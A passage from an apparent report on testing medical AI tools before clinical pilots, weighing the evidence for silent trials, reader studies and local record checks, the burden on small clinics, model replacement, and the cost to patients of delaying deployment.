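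Two other guidelines apply to later trials. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, SPIRIT-AI covers the plan for a trial and CONSORT-AI covers the report of its results, including an analysis of the system's errors.

### How much of the programme rests on evidence

Experiments with many models have shown that freezing the instructions, repeating questions and counting omissions can each change the measured risk, so the case for doing all three is fairly strong. Experiments with physicians also support planting errors in the model's advice, because average scores can hide how often clinicians follow advice that is wrong.

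The evidence for silent trials is less direct, because the drop from 0.90 to 0.50 is a single example and involved a model that read images of infants' kidneys. It is still reasonable to expect live records to expose faults in a language model's input, since Penda and the Brussels hospital both found such faults after launch.

The order of the steps, the 1% limit, the weekly sample of 50 and the rules for retesting are matters of judgement. Nobody seems to have compared hospitals that follow such a programme with hospitals that don't, so the number of injuries it would prevent is unknown.

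### Small clinics, short-lived models and the cost of delay

A clinic with three doctors can't do all of this. Even 300 cases take 100 hours to grade if two reviewers each spend ten minutes per answer. But much of the work doesn't need repeating at every site. A group of clinics, a health ministry or the company could pay for the large case set and the reader study, as long as someone independent graded the results.

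Local testing can be small. A clinic could run 30 of its own records through the system and check that the model receives the right documents and understands local abbreviations. If all 30 work, a fault that affects more than about one record in ten is unlikely. This check might well have caught Penda's "FGC" problem if the abbreviation was common in its notes, but 30 records are too few to reveal much about rare errors. *AI is already in the theatre of war* argues that staged, audited evaluation can be adapted to places with few resources, but it doesn't show what the testing would cost.

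Another objection is that the company may replace the model before the tests end. This is a good reason to automate step 2 and keep the silent trial to weeks where possible. It is a weaker reason to skip the reader study, because some of the study's results depend on the doctors and the screen rather than the model. If doctors ignore a yellow warning from one model, they will probably ignore the same warning from its successor. But a new model may make more persuasive errors, so the earlier result isn't enough on its own.

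A hospital also shouldn't keep a worse model just because it has already tested that one. If the new version does better on the difficult cases and the random sample, patients may be safer with a quick switch and close monitoring than with another six months of the old version.

The strongest objection to testing before a pilot is that, where care is already poor, patients suffer during the delay if the tool would have prevented serious mistakes. By the Kenyan trial's adjusted estimate, each month of delay at a clinic with 3,000 patients a month would lead to about 15 avoidable treatment failures. Given the trial's margin of error, the effect could range from 39 more failures to three fewer.

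Given that uncertainty, delaying a pilot could harm patients or make little difference to them. In Kano, physicians who examined the patients found little or no improvement in the health workers' plans, so a delay there would have done patients very little harm. A clinic with urgent needs could shorten the programme by running the silent trial and the reader study at the same time and starting the pilot with a few clinicians and a daily review. Skipping the check of local records would save only a few days and could leave the most obvious faults in place.

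Whether a result is acceptable also depends on the quality of existing care. A severe error rate of 1% may be intolerable in a specialist hospital but an improvement in a clinic whose staff make severe errors in 5% of visits. The clinic would still need to know whether the tool's errors replace the staff's errors or add to them, which can't be determined from the model's error rate alone.
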